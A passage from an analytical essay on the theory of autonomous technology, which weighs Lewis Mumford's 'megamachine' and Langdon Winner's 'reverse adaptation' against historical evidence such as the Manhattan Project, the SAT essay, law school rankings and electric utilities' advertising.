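This evidence counts against the idea that the workers were slaves, but it doesn't rule out compulsion. Conscripts also get food and pay, and a farmer whom officials summoned to Giza may not have been free to refuse. The barracks, bakeries and tallies of days fit a centrally commanded organization very well, but fit less well with the claim that each worker was "unmoved by any internal impulse". Mumford knew that the men had painted gang names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks, but he still pictured them as having given up all initiative. Such names suggest pride and perhaps rivalry, and pride and regular meals are reasons to work besides fear. Mumford half conceded this when he wrote that even "the meanest drudge" shared vicariously in the wonders of the new cities.

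Mumford also thought the machine was extremely fragile, since it worked only while people believed in the king. Soon after the great pyramids, he wrote, came a revolt so shattering that centuries passed before anyone reunited Egypt. But the Old Kingdom lasted well over three centuries after Khufu, who built the largest pyramid, so the machine wasn't especially fragile. Historians also blame the kingdom's end on drought and on provincial governors who had become too powerful. The lament of Ipuwer, which Mumford cited as testimony to the revolt, is a literary text that many Egyptologists date to a later period.

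### The modern version

Mumford wrote that the megamachine would start up again wherever an army, a bureaucracy and a priesthood worked together under one command. The best answer to the cultural historian Leo Marx is therefore that nobody had to hand the pattern down. Marx complained, as Swer (2004) reports in *Technics and (para)praxis*, that Mumford never adequately explained how it had passed from ancient Egyptians to modern Europeans. In Mumford's history of Europe, absolute monarchs concentrated power, the states that succeeded them claimed the same powers more broadly, and governments brought back conscription. Stalin's version relied on terror, as the ancient one had, and was slow to produce enough technicians and scientists because the revolutionaries kept purging their own ranks.

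Mumford's central modern case was the American atomic bomb project. He cast the wartime president as the king and the "secret enclave of scientists" as the priesthood, with a greatly enlarged bureaucracy, army and industry around them. The project's details fit his account well. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women at control panels separated uranium without being told so, turning knobs to keep needles within a set range. Almost anyone who could watch a dial could have replaced them. Some of the scientists knew exactly what the bomb was for. In July 1945 about seventy of them petitioned the president not to use it before offering Japan public terms of surrender, but the bombing went ahead.

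In peacetime, scientists, generals and companies want different things, and the threat of war gives them a shared purpose. Mumford therefore thought that keeping the threat alive was the surest way to hold these groups together, and he called the Cold War an "essential device for expanding the megamachine". To support this, he wrote that the atomic energy programme had cost $35 billion in twenty years, more than all American military spending in the Second World War. That comparison is badly wrong, because the United States spent roughly $300 billion on the war. His figure for the Cold War budget, over $50 billion a year, supports his point well enough.

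The title of the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, refers both to the American military headquarters and to five elements that reinforce one another: politics, power (meaning physical energy), productivity, profit and publicity. Cheap energy raises output, sales of the output bring in profit, and some of the profit pays for more machines and more energy. Governments protect the arrangement and buy much of what it produces. Publicity matters because modern producers, unlike the pharaohs, have to sell what they make, and people might otherwise stop buying once they had enough. University of Brighton's *Lewis Mumford* summarizes the argument that without constant advertising, production would level off at the rate needed to replace worn-out goods, and that producers prevent this with consumer credit, planned obsolescence and changes of fashion.

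Computers automated work in the new machine, which reduced its dependence on people who might disobey, the worst weakness of the old one. They could also watch people. Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, describes how Mumford imagined a "Central Computer" that would replace the king as the final decision-maker and from which people could hide no action or conversation. An overseer on a building site sees only the workers in front of him, so a pharaoh's subjects must have kept some freedom because nobody was looking. A computer that collects and searches everyone's records could remove that freedom without any additional guards.

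Mumford called this future possible but "not determined". He also thought enthusiasts overrated computers, which he believed could follow programs but not invent them. His worry about surveillance did not depend on this claim, which is no longer true.

### What keeps people in it

The modern megamachine seldom relies on physical punishment. Mumford asked why people had surrendered to it so easily, and answered that it had fulfilled one of democracy's promises, that everyone should have a share of the goods. He called the arrangement a "magnificent bribe". Each person may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged minority could hardly have had before. In return, people must ask for nothing the system doesn't provide, and must take everything it offers in the quantities it requires.

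Mumford imagined a defender asking whether this wasn't a fair bargain. He didn't deny that the goods were real or that many were admirable. He objected that people had not considered the drawbacks, including the risk of nuclear extermination, and that they couldn't change their minds later: "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

The history of the car shows how a choice can disappear in this way, though the steps here are not Mumford's. A family that buys a car can go where it likes. As more families buy cars, shops move to the edge of town, and buses lose passengers and then routes. After some years, people who would rather walk to the shops have none within walking distance, even though nobody banned walking.

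The claim that people must take everything on offer is harder to believe, since plenty of households have done without a television and suffered no penalty. Loeb describes a penalty that applies in some cases, which he calls "megatechnic blackmail". Once nearly everyone has accepted a technology, people keep using it mainly because they fear what they would lose by leaving. For example, someone who quits a social network may lose touch with friends who remain on it. No official has to impose this penalty, and it grows as more people take the bribe.

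The bribe works together with the "myth" in the title of Mumford's two volumes, which he defined as the belief that the machine is absolutely irresistible and ultimately beneficial to anyone who doesn't oppose it. This belief discourages people who dislike the machine from fighting it, because they expect to lose, and it leaves those who might be able to fight it with no reason to try.

A ruler's power can become irresistible because people believe it is. Suppose a king has 10,000 workers and enough guards to punish 100 of them a day. A worker who refuses alone is certain to be punished. If 5,000 refuse together, each has a one in fifty chance of being punished that day. So everyone obeys as long as they expect the others to obey, even though the king couldn't cope if half of them refused. The example is not Mumford's, but it shows how he could consistently describe the ancient machine as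 both immensely powerful and liable to collapse all at once.

The example also bears on an objection by the historian Rosalind Williams, quoted by Swer, that the myths may be empty illusions but "the systems themselves are quite real". Swer replies that even an authoritarian system has no influence once people withdraw the consent it needs to operate. He is right when large numbers of people withdraw it, but a single worker who sees through the myth still has to face the guards. The machine stops only if many people lose faith at about the same time and know that others have too. Automation makes this harder, because it reduces the number of people whose consent matters.

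### Who is in command

It is doubtful whether any of this counts as autonomous technology, because the ancient machine plainly had commanders and beneficiaries. Mumford cites an Egyptian prince whose tomb received the income of twelve towns, and a cemetery in Middle Egypt where the graves were poorest while the pyramids were being built. Seymour Melman's remark that men can be captives only of other men fits this case.

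Mumford is less clear about who commands the modern machine, because he described it in two ways. In his account of the bomb project, a president gives orders. In the 1964 essay, the centre of authority "now lies in the system itself", no visible person issues commands, and even the managers and scientists are trapped in the organization they invented. A writer in Physics Today, commenting on the 1970 book, understood the megamachine in this second sense, as a techno-economic system that "autonomously rules" the lives of unwitting citizens.

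Swer thinks this gets Mumford wrong. He reads Mumford as a voluntarist who held that the human mind drives all technical change and that people only seem to lose control of technology when they lose control of themselves. Mumford probably did believe this. He wrote that the compulsions behind authoritarian technology are older than the wheel, and he took much of his psychology from Freud. But "voluntarism" is an odd name for a theory in which unconscious drives push everyone, including the rulers, because a president driven by a compulsion isn't really directing technology, even if everyone obeys him.

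People can command the modern machine and benefit from it without being able to stop it, so it is more useful to ask whether its leaders could have halted it. The record is mixed. In November 1969, while Mumford was finishing his book, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States dismantled its programme. No president gave up nuclear weapons. If irrational compulsion were the reason, a calmer president should have been able to give them up. But several presidents of very different temperaments kept them, and all could point to the Soviet arsenal.

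Mumford described how the first kings came into conflict with other kings whose claims were just as arrogant, but he treated war mainly as a way for rulers to enlarge their machines. He hardly considered that fear of a rival might prevent a sane ruler from dismantling one. As a result, his account explains why subjects obey much better than it explains why rulers keep the machine running.

### Two kinds of technics

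Mumford differed from Ellul most sharply over whether another kind of technology is possible. Ellul ruled it out because he thought modern techniques come only as a single whole. Mumford held that two kinds have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Authoritarian technics is centred on the system, immensely powerful and unstable. Democratic technics is small in scale, relies mostly on human skill and animal energy, and stays under the active direction of the craftsman or farmer even when it uses machines. It is weaker but more durable, because it is widely spread and makes modest demands. In his view, it had supported every historic culture up to his own day but was close to disappearing.

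This is an advantage over Ellul's position. If the two kinds coexisted for five thousand years, nothing in the nature of technology requires the authoritarian kind, and people who want an alternative can look at how earlier societies managed it.

One of Mumford's examples of work free from the slave-driver's whip is the pottery of fifth-century Athens, but Athenian potteries used slaves. Size makes democratic control harder, as he said, but it doesn't determine who has control, since an elected council can oversee a large waterworks and the owner of a small workshop can be a tyrant.

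Mumford was also unclear about whether the difference lies in the equipment or in how people organize its use. In 1964 he described the conflict as embedded in technology itself. Swer, drawing on the later books, locates it mostly in the outlook of the society that builds and runs the equipment. Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, faces the same difficulty with AI scribes, which record and summarize conversations between doctors and patients. He suspects that such tools inherently favour control, but he also says that the outcome depends on whether doctors spend the time they save with their patients or have to see more of them. If so, the device is not authoritarian in itself, and whoever sets the doctors' schedules matters more than the software.

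Mumford said that control over childbirth was already passing from hospital routine back to the mother, a claim that can be roughly tested. He was partly right, in that many hospitals dropped practices such as routine enemas and the exclusion of fathers, largely because parents and reformers objected. But the share of American births by caesarean section rose from about one in twenty in 1965 to nearly one in three today.

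## How human ends are refitted to the available means

In Mumford's bribe, people receive things they already wanted. Winner thought that living with large technical systems also changes what people want. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Similarly, someone who owns a drill might start looking for places to put up shelves.

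A household drill does little harm this way. Winner was thinking of means that nobody can simply set aside, such as a telephone network or a national testing system. He first described how this reversal happens to individuals, then listed five patterns of it in large organizations.

### Using a system and utilizing its products

Winner reserved the word "use" for the whole sequence, from choosing an end to enjoying the result. In a large system, hardly anyone carries out the whole sequence. Most people take part only at the last stage, as consumers, which Winner called utilization. They accept and enjoy the products of a process but did not set its goals or choose its design, and take no part in running it. For example, someone who drills a hole uses the drill but only utilizes the power grid.

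Winner placed the important cases of reverse adaptation at the middle stage, where other people come in as working parts of the system. A clerk who works on the means every day and rarely hears anyone discuss the ends will tend to judge the work by how smoothly the means operate.

Utilization is less passive than Winner made it sound. A commuter who had no say in the timetable can still tell that the train is late, and can stop taking it if there is another way to work. Utilization is also not new, since a medieval townsman who bought bread had no part in running the mill. But people now depend on far more processes they have no part in running, and consumers usually complain about how well a system works, not about what it is for.

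### Habits of work and unexamined ends

People whose jobs require efficiency, speed and exact measurement may start to apply the same standards to everything else. Winner's example was "reading dynamics", the speed-reading method associated with Evelyn Wood, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. The method is sensible for a pile of memos but a poor way to read a book worth thinking about. Winner recalled Nietzsche's advice that readers should go for a walk and ponder what they had read.

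The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, argued that modern society demands more problem-solving, self-control and measurement than any earlier one, and that families and schools train children to meet these demands. He called the part of the personality that does this work the technological ego. In his view, it keeps play, fantasy and feeling in second place even when there is no work to do. If he was right, people hold themselves to technical standards without anyone else having to enforce them. Ellul thought that understanding the process did not free anyone from it, and he counted himself among the people it had shaped.

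The evidence for this route is thin. Keniston studied a small group of Harvard students, many of whom rejected the careers their education had prepared them for. They show that the demands were heavy, but the training had not worked on them. Measured work could also have the opposite effect, so that a man who watches the clock all week leaves his watch at home when he goes fishing. Winner admitted that the habits of work need not spread to the rest of life, but wrote that he could hardly see how they would not in the long run. A fair test would check whether people in closely measured jobs are more likely than people in loosely measured ones to measure their leisure, for example by counting the books they read or timing their walks.

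People can also stop examining their ends without any change in personality. Ellul argued that people tend to treat their ends as settled, or too obvious to discuss, just when their means become very effective. They still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but they stop asking what these require and put their effort into finding better methods and better ways to compare them. This led him to think that choice becomes almost automatic. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Mars Hill Audio quotes alongside extracts from Winner's book, described an exchange in which things people once prized for themselves become worthwhile only if they help achieve something else, while know-how becomes an ultimate value.

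Suppose a town council is discussing a bypass. The engineers bring figures for journey times, accidents and cost. One councillor thinks that people already drive too much, but she has no figures of her own and no agenda item under which to raise it. However firmly she holds her view, the meeting will still spend two hours comparing routes. Because the procedure admits only one sort of reason, this can happen without anyone in the room having a technological ego. This is a better mechanism than Keniston's because it explains why the push continues despite individual objections.

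The refitting of ends to means also has a limit, because people can reconsider the ends. In 1959, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors cancelled seven of the ten freeways that engineers had planned for the city, but only after whole neighbourhoods protested.

### From moving about to needing a car

People turn general needs, such as mobility and nutrition, into wants for particular things, and Winner thought that the available equipment determines which ones. The wish to move about becomes the wish to own a car. The need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Each particular want then commits people to the other things it depends on. A car is useless without roads, fuel and repair shops, so every driver has a reason to support all of them. Winner wrote that he voted for the whole of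 Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, each time he switched on his electric typewriter.

Using the switch wasn't much of a vote, because he couldn't choose between coal and hydroelectric power with it. He could also have typed all day and then spent the evening campaigning for cleaner plants.

The car example also fails to separate a change in a person's ends from a change in her options. A woman who says she needs a car may only mean that the bus is too slow. Her end is still to get to work, and only her options have changed. Suppose the drive takes 30 minutes and the bus takes 70, and the city opens a tram line that takes 25 minutes, costs less than the car and runs until midnight. If she sells the car, she wanted it only to get to work. If she keeps it, can't say what it gives her that the tram doesn't, and resents what it costs, then owning a car has probably become an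 end for her. Most of Winner's examples fit either description, so they show only that people depend on particular equipment and leave open whether their ends have changed.

### The college entrance test

Once people have settled on a means, they want to know how well it is working, and for that they need another technique, one that measures. Any such technique registers some things and leaves out the rest. Winner argued that people and institutions then have to fit themselves to the measurement, because otherwise they can't get a proper evaluation at all. He took his example from the tests that American colleges use to choose their students:

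1. Colleges want applicants who can read, reason and write, and they have to compare a very large number of them.
2. A machine can score the tests cheaply, but only if the answers are pencil marks in squares, so the test leaves out writing.
3. College places depend on the scores, so pupils practise what is on the test. Winner wrote that it was not unusual for final-year pupils to spend most of their time on this.
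4. Teachers assign fewer essays, because essays don't raise anyone's score.
5. Pupils write worse, and the scores don't show it.

There is good evidence that the growing number of candidates put pressure on examiners. The Hoover Institution recounts that the first College Board examinations, in June 1901, had 978 candidates, who wrote essays and worked out problems in full. By Winner's time, about a million pupils a year were taking the Board's main test, the SAT. At ten minutes an essay, marking a million essays would take more than eighty people a year of full-time work.

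The last step is much less certain. Winner relied on a second-hand worry rather than a measurement. In January 1976 a College Board official told the *New York Times* that teachers were telling him schools would not value writing if the Board did not require it. The timing also fits poorly. TIME's *New College Boards* describes how the Board began trying short-answer tests in 1937, and how Harvard, Yale, Princeton and nine other colleges held out for the essay examination. They had given in by the early 1940s, some thirty years before the alarm about writing. Winner could have replied that few pupils took the tests then, so few schools had a reason to adapt.

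It isn't clear that writing got worse. Rothman (1990) reported on national assessments in which achievement in reading and writing had improved little since the early 1970s, but had not declined. Those comparisons start too late to rule out an earlier fall. When a writer for the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine interviewed college staff in 1977 for *Johnny Can't Write. Who Cares*, one after another said there had been no decline, then described how much trouble the students had with writing. Dartmouth picks its students, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the bad writing was older than the complaint. In the same year, a panel investigating falling SAT scores found that pupils were writing less. It also found less homework, easier textbooks and lighter courses, any of which could have been the reason.

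The College Board provided a better test of whether teachers follow the measure in 2005, when it added a 25-minute essay to the SAT. If they do, writing should have come back to classrooms, and the Board was counting on this. Education Week reported in 1988 that a Board panel thought a writing test would send schools "a very strong message". In 2005 the Board's president told Education Week that the test should "drive a better education system", and that schools had already stepped up their writing programmes.

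Noeth and Kobrin (2007), two College Board researchers, surveyed English teachers in November 2006 for *Writing Changes in the Nation's K–12 Education System*. Of the 4,922 who finished the survey, roughly nine in ten said writing had become a higher priority over the past three years, and 86 per cent said teachers were setting more writing in class. About two-thirds of the teachers who had noticed changes in priorities or attitudes called the new SAT section a major or minor factor. These figures need discounting, because the Board was asking about the effects of its own product and only 9 per cent of the teachers it approached finished the survey. Even so, the true effect is unlikely to be zero.

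Three-fifths of the teachers also said they had used SAT-type essays and scoring guides in their classrooms. This supports Winner more than the supposed decline does. Writing came back into lessons partly in a form the Board could score, as a 25-minute essay giving a point of view on a set issue, scored from one to six by each of two readers. In a report that Jerz quotes, the National Council of Teachers of English objected that preparing pupils for this essay prepares them poorly for writing in college and at work.

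The same episode counts against the idea that the measure was beyond human control. The Board changed the test to change the schools, although it did so almost thirty years after teachers had complained. Grabill (2016), in *Why the New SAT is a Reminder to Improve the Teaching of Writing*, noted that the Board had made the essay optional by 2016. That change might have shown whether teachers would drop writing again, but there was little data to check. Wexler, in *We Get National Reading Test Results*, points out that the government tested pupils' writing in 2017 and never released the results.

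### When the measure becomes the goal

None of this proves that teachers changed their minds about what education is for. A teacher who stops assigning essays because her pupils need high scores may regret it. She has adapted her conduct to the test without changing her ends.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder to distinguish responding to incentives from changing one's values. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants had to compare places with different missions, such as corporate practice, research or service to poor communities, and this made many of them think about what they wanted from the law. Once the rankings appeared, a school that kept an unusual mission fell in the list and lost donations and applicants, and most schools conformed to the rankings. Nguyen treats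 the administrators as responding to incentives, and thinks their own values may not have changed. He worries more about the students. Some had a practical reason to care about rank, since employers look at it too, but most seemed to just want the "best" school, and took "best" to mean the highest-ranked.

Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people or groups whose values are rich, or still forming, meet a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. He borrows a case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the ranking published it with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the list. Because no money or other concrete reward depended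 on their rank, this case is better evidence of a changed end than the SAT is, even if governments also enjoy the prestige.

### Real needs that are not autonomous

People have always wanted what was available. Nobody in the Bronze Age wanted a piano, but it would be odd to conclude that a love of the piano is a corruption of some older, purer wish.

Economists had argued about this before Winner wrote. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, thought it contrary to common sense that wants stay just as urgent however much people already have. He added, in a passage that Lipton quotes in *The Mythology of Affluence*, that a want can't be urgent if someone has to contrive it, least of all if the producer who satisfies it does so. Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are likely to be innate, and that people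 learn the rest from those around them. No one wanted novels before there were novels, and schools work hard to give children a taste for them, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. He said they try to, but each is only one influence among many, and customers can always buy from a rival.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want does not settle its worth, and Winner was careful not to claim otherwise. A man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener feels a need as real to him as any other, and Winner thought it wrong to call that need false. He claimed only that needs like this are not autonomous, because they exist largely to suit the system that supplies them. He accepted that needs have always depended on what a society could make, but argued that the planned stimulation of need had become far greater than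 in any earlier period.

This answer is incomplete. Firms may benefit from a need they did nothing to create, so the benefit alone doesn't explain the need. And people can't use a difference of degree between periods to decide which of their own desires they should be suspicious of.

Hayek's second point weakens Winner's argument less than it seems to. Ford promoted the Edsel heavily from 1957 and dropped it in 1959 because too few people wanted it, as Hayek would expect. But the people who turned it down presumably bought some other car. Hayek granted that producers' combined but uncoordinated efforts are part of the environment in which tastes develop. If a thousand firms advertise cars and none advertises walking, buyers can choose freely among the cars and still end up wanting to drive, without anyone having planned it. This unplanned influence is enough to support Winner's thesis, which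 is about technology that nobody directs.

### Telling adaptation from learning

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a related problem through the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, asks how the fox differs from someone who sensibly adjusts his wishes to his means. He answers that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that the real explanation for his preference works only while it stays hidden. If the fox recognized that he dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them, he couldn't go on believing that he dislikes them for their taste.

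Colburn takes a second example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They would say they want it because they like the taste. If somebody tells them about the frames, they may find good reasons of their own for wanting it, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

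This suggests testing a need by telling people where it came from and seeing what they do. The man with the garage door may answer that the opener still saves him getting out in the rain, in which case he learned something useful from the advertisement. But the test misses most of what troubled Winner, because people already know about much of the influence on them. Pupils, for example, know why they are practising for the SAT.

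Nguyen's account covers these open cases, since he thinks people can consent to capture. Two friends of a relative of his wore step counters on a European holiday, and they skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not walked enough. Other people wear the same device for a few months and take it off if they don't feel any better, so they are still judging the number by their health. Learning also leaves people able to disagree with whoever taught them. Nguyen came to jazz through a friend's enthusiasms and developed his own, as the friend had hoped.

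The evidence therefore has to come from cases where the measure and the purpose conflict, as when someone's knees begin to hurt before they reach their step target. It also has to show what people do, because Nguyen thinks that many still describe their values in the old words while basing their decisions on the number. Nearly all academics, for example, would say in a survey that they care about truth.

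Removing the reward is another way to separate the cases, and the SAT essay would have been a good test. Teachers who had assigned essays only to raise scores should have assigned fewer once colleges stopped asking for the essay, which would mean that their ends had never changed. Others might have moved on to longer pieces that pupils plan and revise, which would mean that they had come to value writing through the test. In a case of reverse adaptation, teachers would still be drilling the 25-minute essay years later and would say that this is what good writing is.

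## How large technical systems come to set their own goals

Teachers and pupils adapt to a test they did not design, but Winner thought that the people who run a large technical system can go further and change the goals it exists to serve. He built up to this claim through two simpler ideas, drift and the technological imperative, neither of which requires anyone to be defending an organization's interests.

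### Drift

The wrecked supertanker was Winner's example of drift, the buildup of side effects that nobody chose. He didn't think such unpredictability was new, and he quoted the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who warned that nobody can tell at the start of an action how it will end. But he noticed that many of the harms people called unforeseen would have been easy to foresee. City noise, for example, had been rising for years, and councils could have limited it before it endangered health.

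Winner's explanation was that people hope a new technology will turn out to be useful beyond its first purpose. A society that allowed only planned effects would lose most of these extra benefits, so people put up with the unplanned harms as well. He wrote that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that plans for an innovation rarely include a step for preventing them.

Drift also weakens the usual democratic remedy. In the standard theory of American politics, people who stand to lose from a change organize and bargain. But they can't organize against a harm they don't know about, and by the time they learn of it, they can often only ask for compensation. Winner called this "barndoor closure". He noted that social scientists began studying the effects of television on children after children had been watching it for almost thirty years.

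He went too far in writing that precautions had been virtually unheard of until recently. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The year before, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. The government began certifying aircraft in the 1920s. Poisonings and crashes are sudden and easy to trace, so drift is probably worst where harm is slow and has many causes.

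Drift can explain why nobody is steering, but not why a particular system keeps growing in the same direction.

### The technological imperative

Winner used "technological imperative" for what a technical system requires from society in order to keep working. This includes other equipment and organizations, as well as resources such as energy, materials and labour. For example, there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them, and hospitals then had to find donors.

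Meeting one requirement can create others. Winner quoted the economic historian David Landes on how this happened in the industrial revolution. In Landes's account, textile machines created a demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines were made of iron, and making iron took more coal. The need to move all these goods made railways and steamships worth building, and these required iron and coal too.

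The reasoning at each step is practical. Once people have chosen a means to an end, they must also provide whatever it needs to work. Winner said that this logic also applies outside technology, and compared having a technology to having a child. He thought the logic was unusually powerful in modern societies because people's lives depend on their technical systems, so someone who opposes a new power station can seem to want others to go without heat.

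The argument is weakest on how much a society must build. Winner wrote that a society that runs on electricity must build enough power plants to meet the need, as if the need were fixed. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years until 1973. Over the next ten years, as prices rose, it grew by only about a quarter. Companies cancelled dozens of planned nuclear reactors, and the country still had electricity. People who use electricity need power plants, but how many depends on the price of electricity and on what electrical equipment they have bought.

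### From size to the control of ends

Companies therefore have a reason to influence the need itself, and Winner's explanation of how they come to do so begins with size. A large system has many interdependent parts, and it also depends on things outside it, such as fuel, customers and laws. If any of these fails, the whole system may stop, so the people who run it try to control as many of them as possible. They do this by planning, which here means controlling future conditions as well as predicting them.

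The last step concerns the system's purpose. Voters and customers are supposed to decide what a system is for, but because they can change their minds, they are one more source of uncertainty. Winner concluded that a system's ends can come to be treated as an "input" like any other and included in the plan.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a power station and must pay $100 million a year on the debt whether or not the station runs. If customers buy 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the debt costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they buy only 4 billion, it costs 2.5 cents. The station takes eight years to build, so the managers had to guess demand long in advance. If they guessed too high, they could accept the loss or advertise electric heating to raise sales. If each extra kilowatt-hour brings in 2 cents more than the fuel costs, a $3 million campaign pays for itself by raising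 sales from 4 billion to 4.15 billion, an increase of less than 4 per cent. The company was set up to meet demand for electricity, but it now has a financial reason to increase that demand.

Winner often wrote as though systems made such decisions themselves, but he said he meant large bodies of people and equipment, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". Restating Ellul's claim about autonomy with people as the subjects caused trouble for it, but Winner's argument still holds when restated this way. For example, managers who have borrowed against future demand try to make sure that the demand appears.

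But nothing forces them to take each step. They can also deal with uncertainty by keeping stocks of fuel, buying from several suppliers, or building smaller stations that take less time to finish. These options cost money, and in a growing market control may be cheaper. Winner claimed only that the last step "can happen". He also mocked the assumption that moving away from very large systems would mean going "backward", as if technology could develop in only one direction.

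### Five patterns

Winner described five ways in which large technical systems come to set their own goals. He claimed only that these become more important as such systems take over more areas of life, not that they are universal.

In the first pattern, companies escape the control of the market. Winner relied here on Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967), which lists three methods. A company can buy its suppliers or sales outlets, use its size to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel. Winner considered this so well established that he called the idea of controlling such firms through the market nostalgic or utopian. He was mistaken, because General Motors' size protected it from small suppliers but not from competition with Toyota. Its share of new cars sold in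 the United States fell from about half in the early 1960s to about a fifth in 2009, when it went bankrupt.

In the second pattern, a system controls the political bodies that are supposed to regulate it. Winner cited the railways, the oil companies and the public utilities, as well as investigations by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, which had found that industries controlled the commissions regulating them. He thought his best examples were public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could more or less write its own instructions. The evidence for this pattern was strong, but the pattern turned out to be reversible. Most of the large American airlines had done well under a federal board that set fares and kept out new competitors. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, although most of these airlines objected, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

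Organizations also look for a new mission after completing the old one. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner thought the real argument for all of these was that the country should not break up such a capable team. He saw the same reasoning in military aircraft. The country might not need a new bomber, but the manufacturer needed the contract and Los Angeles or Seattle depended on the manufacturer, so the bomber became a national need.

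The shuttle fits this account well. President Nixon approved it in 1972, and NASA justified it with forecasts of dozens of flights a year. It flew 135 times in thirty years. But NASA's share of federal spending had fallen from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975, so the agency had little control over its own budget. Two of Winner's other examples ended before his book came out, even though both had contractors, jobs and powerful supporters behind them. Congress stopped paying for the supersonic airliner in 1971, and the army shut down its only anti-missile base in 1976, within months of completing it.

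In the fourth pattern, a system creates the needs it serves. Winner argued that companies have a reason to do this, because a need they can't influence puts their investment at risk. He thought that if needs really were independent of these systems, there would probably be fewer large systems, and they would be less elaborate.

In the fifth pattern, an organization whose growth has slowed announces a crisis, either a threat or a shortage. Winner's example of a threat was the "gap" between American and foreign weapons that the Department of Defense could always find in whatever area it wanted to expand. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, the air force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet stock. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the United States was well ahead. When two rival militaries both do this, each can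 justify its growth by pointing to the other.

A shortage may be real, and Winner did not say that such organizations have to lie. But often only the people who run the system have the figures, so they can decide what kind of shortage it is and which remedies the public hears about. An outsider can see that there isn't enough gas but may have no way of knowing whether better insulation would solve the problem more cheaply than a new pipeline.

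### Selling electricity during an energy crisis

The power companies were Winner's most striking case, because they combined the last two patterns. They spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity, while warning of an energy crisis that required more power stations. Winner called this "double reverse adaptation".

Other people had noticed the contradiction. In *Legal Solution to the Electric Power Crisis*, Permar (1971) proposed controlling demand by regulating the companies' advertising, promotion and rates. Two years later, according to Ecolex, New York's Public Service Commission found that the state's utilities did not have enough fuel to supply all their customers through the winter of 1973–74 and ordered them to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity. A lawyer at the Supreme Court hearing later described the order as an emergency measure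 during the Arab oil boycott, issued together with a reduction in voltage. The voltage went back up once the shortage eased, but the commission kept the ban.

So the shortage was real, and the power companies had not invented it. They did not control this regulator either, since for years it stopped them from promoting their product.

One company, Central Hudson, sued over the advertising ban. It won in 1980 by eight votes to one, as the opinions in Teaching American History's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* show. The majority agreed that the state had a substantial interest in saving energy and accepted that advertising raises demand, reasoning that the company would not otherwise have fought the ban. But it ruled that the ban went too far because it also covered advertisements for electrical devices that would not increase total energy use. Justice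 Blackmun, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the Court had cited no data on whether advertising raises consumption. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, doubted that a monopoly created by the state should have a right to advertise.

This gives Winner some support, since a company defeated a public attempt to restrain demand for its product. But it won on free speech grounds, and the Court left the state free to try a narrower rule.

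Some companies had changed course much earlier. Consolidated Edison began asking its customers to save electricity in 1971. *Selling Conservation* describes how sales staff at the utility PP&L, who had once persuaded customers to use more electricity, came to promote the idea of the conscious consumer who used less. Growth was profitable while each new power station produced cheaper electricity than the last. When fuel and construction became expensive, growth could lose money, especially if regulators were slow to allow higher prices. The network of stations and cables was much the same in both periods, so it can't by itself explain why companies promoted consumption in one and restraint in the other.

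### Whether the patterns need technology

All five patterns could be described as ordinary self-interest. Managers want to keep their jobs, agencies want larger budgets, and companies want friendly regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and his cases included the licensing of workers such as barbers, who don't run a large technical system.

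Organizations without large technical systems can also look for new missions. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity now known as the March of Dimes, raised money to fight polio from 1938. After a successful vaccine arrived in 1955, the charity still had offices and volunteers all over the country, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects instead of closing. Most people would say that this was a good decision, and finding a new purpose is not always an abuse. Winner said that there was nothing inherently wrong with the patterns he described, but he objected that people go on talking as if the ends had come first.

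Winner knew that critics would want to explain all this without technology. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he complained that their view makes studying technology no different from studying welfare policy or taxation. He replied that technical things matter in their own right, and examined claims that some of them require particular political arrangements. The environmentalist Denis Hayes, for example, argued that greater reliance on nuclear power "must lead society toward authoritarianism". France has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s and is still a democracy. But its nuclear sites need armed guards no matter who owns the reactors, while a welfare office needs no comparable protection.

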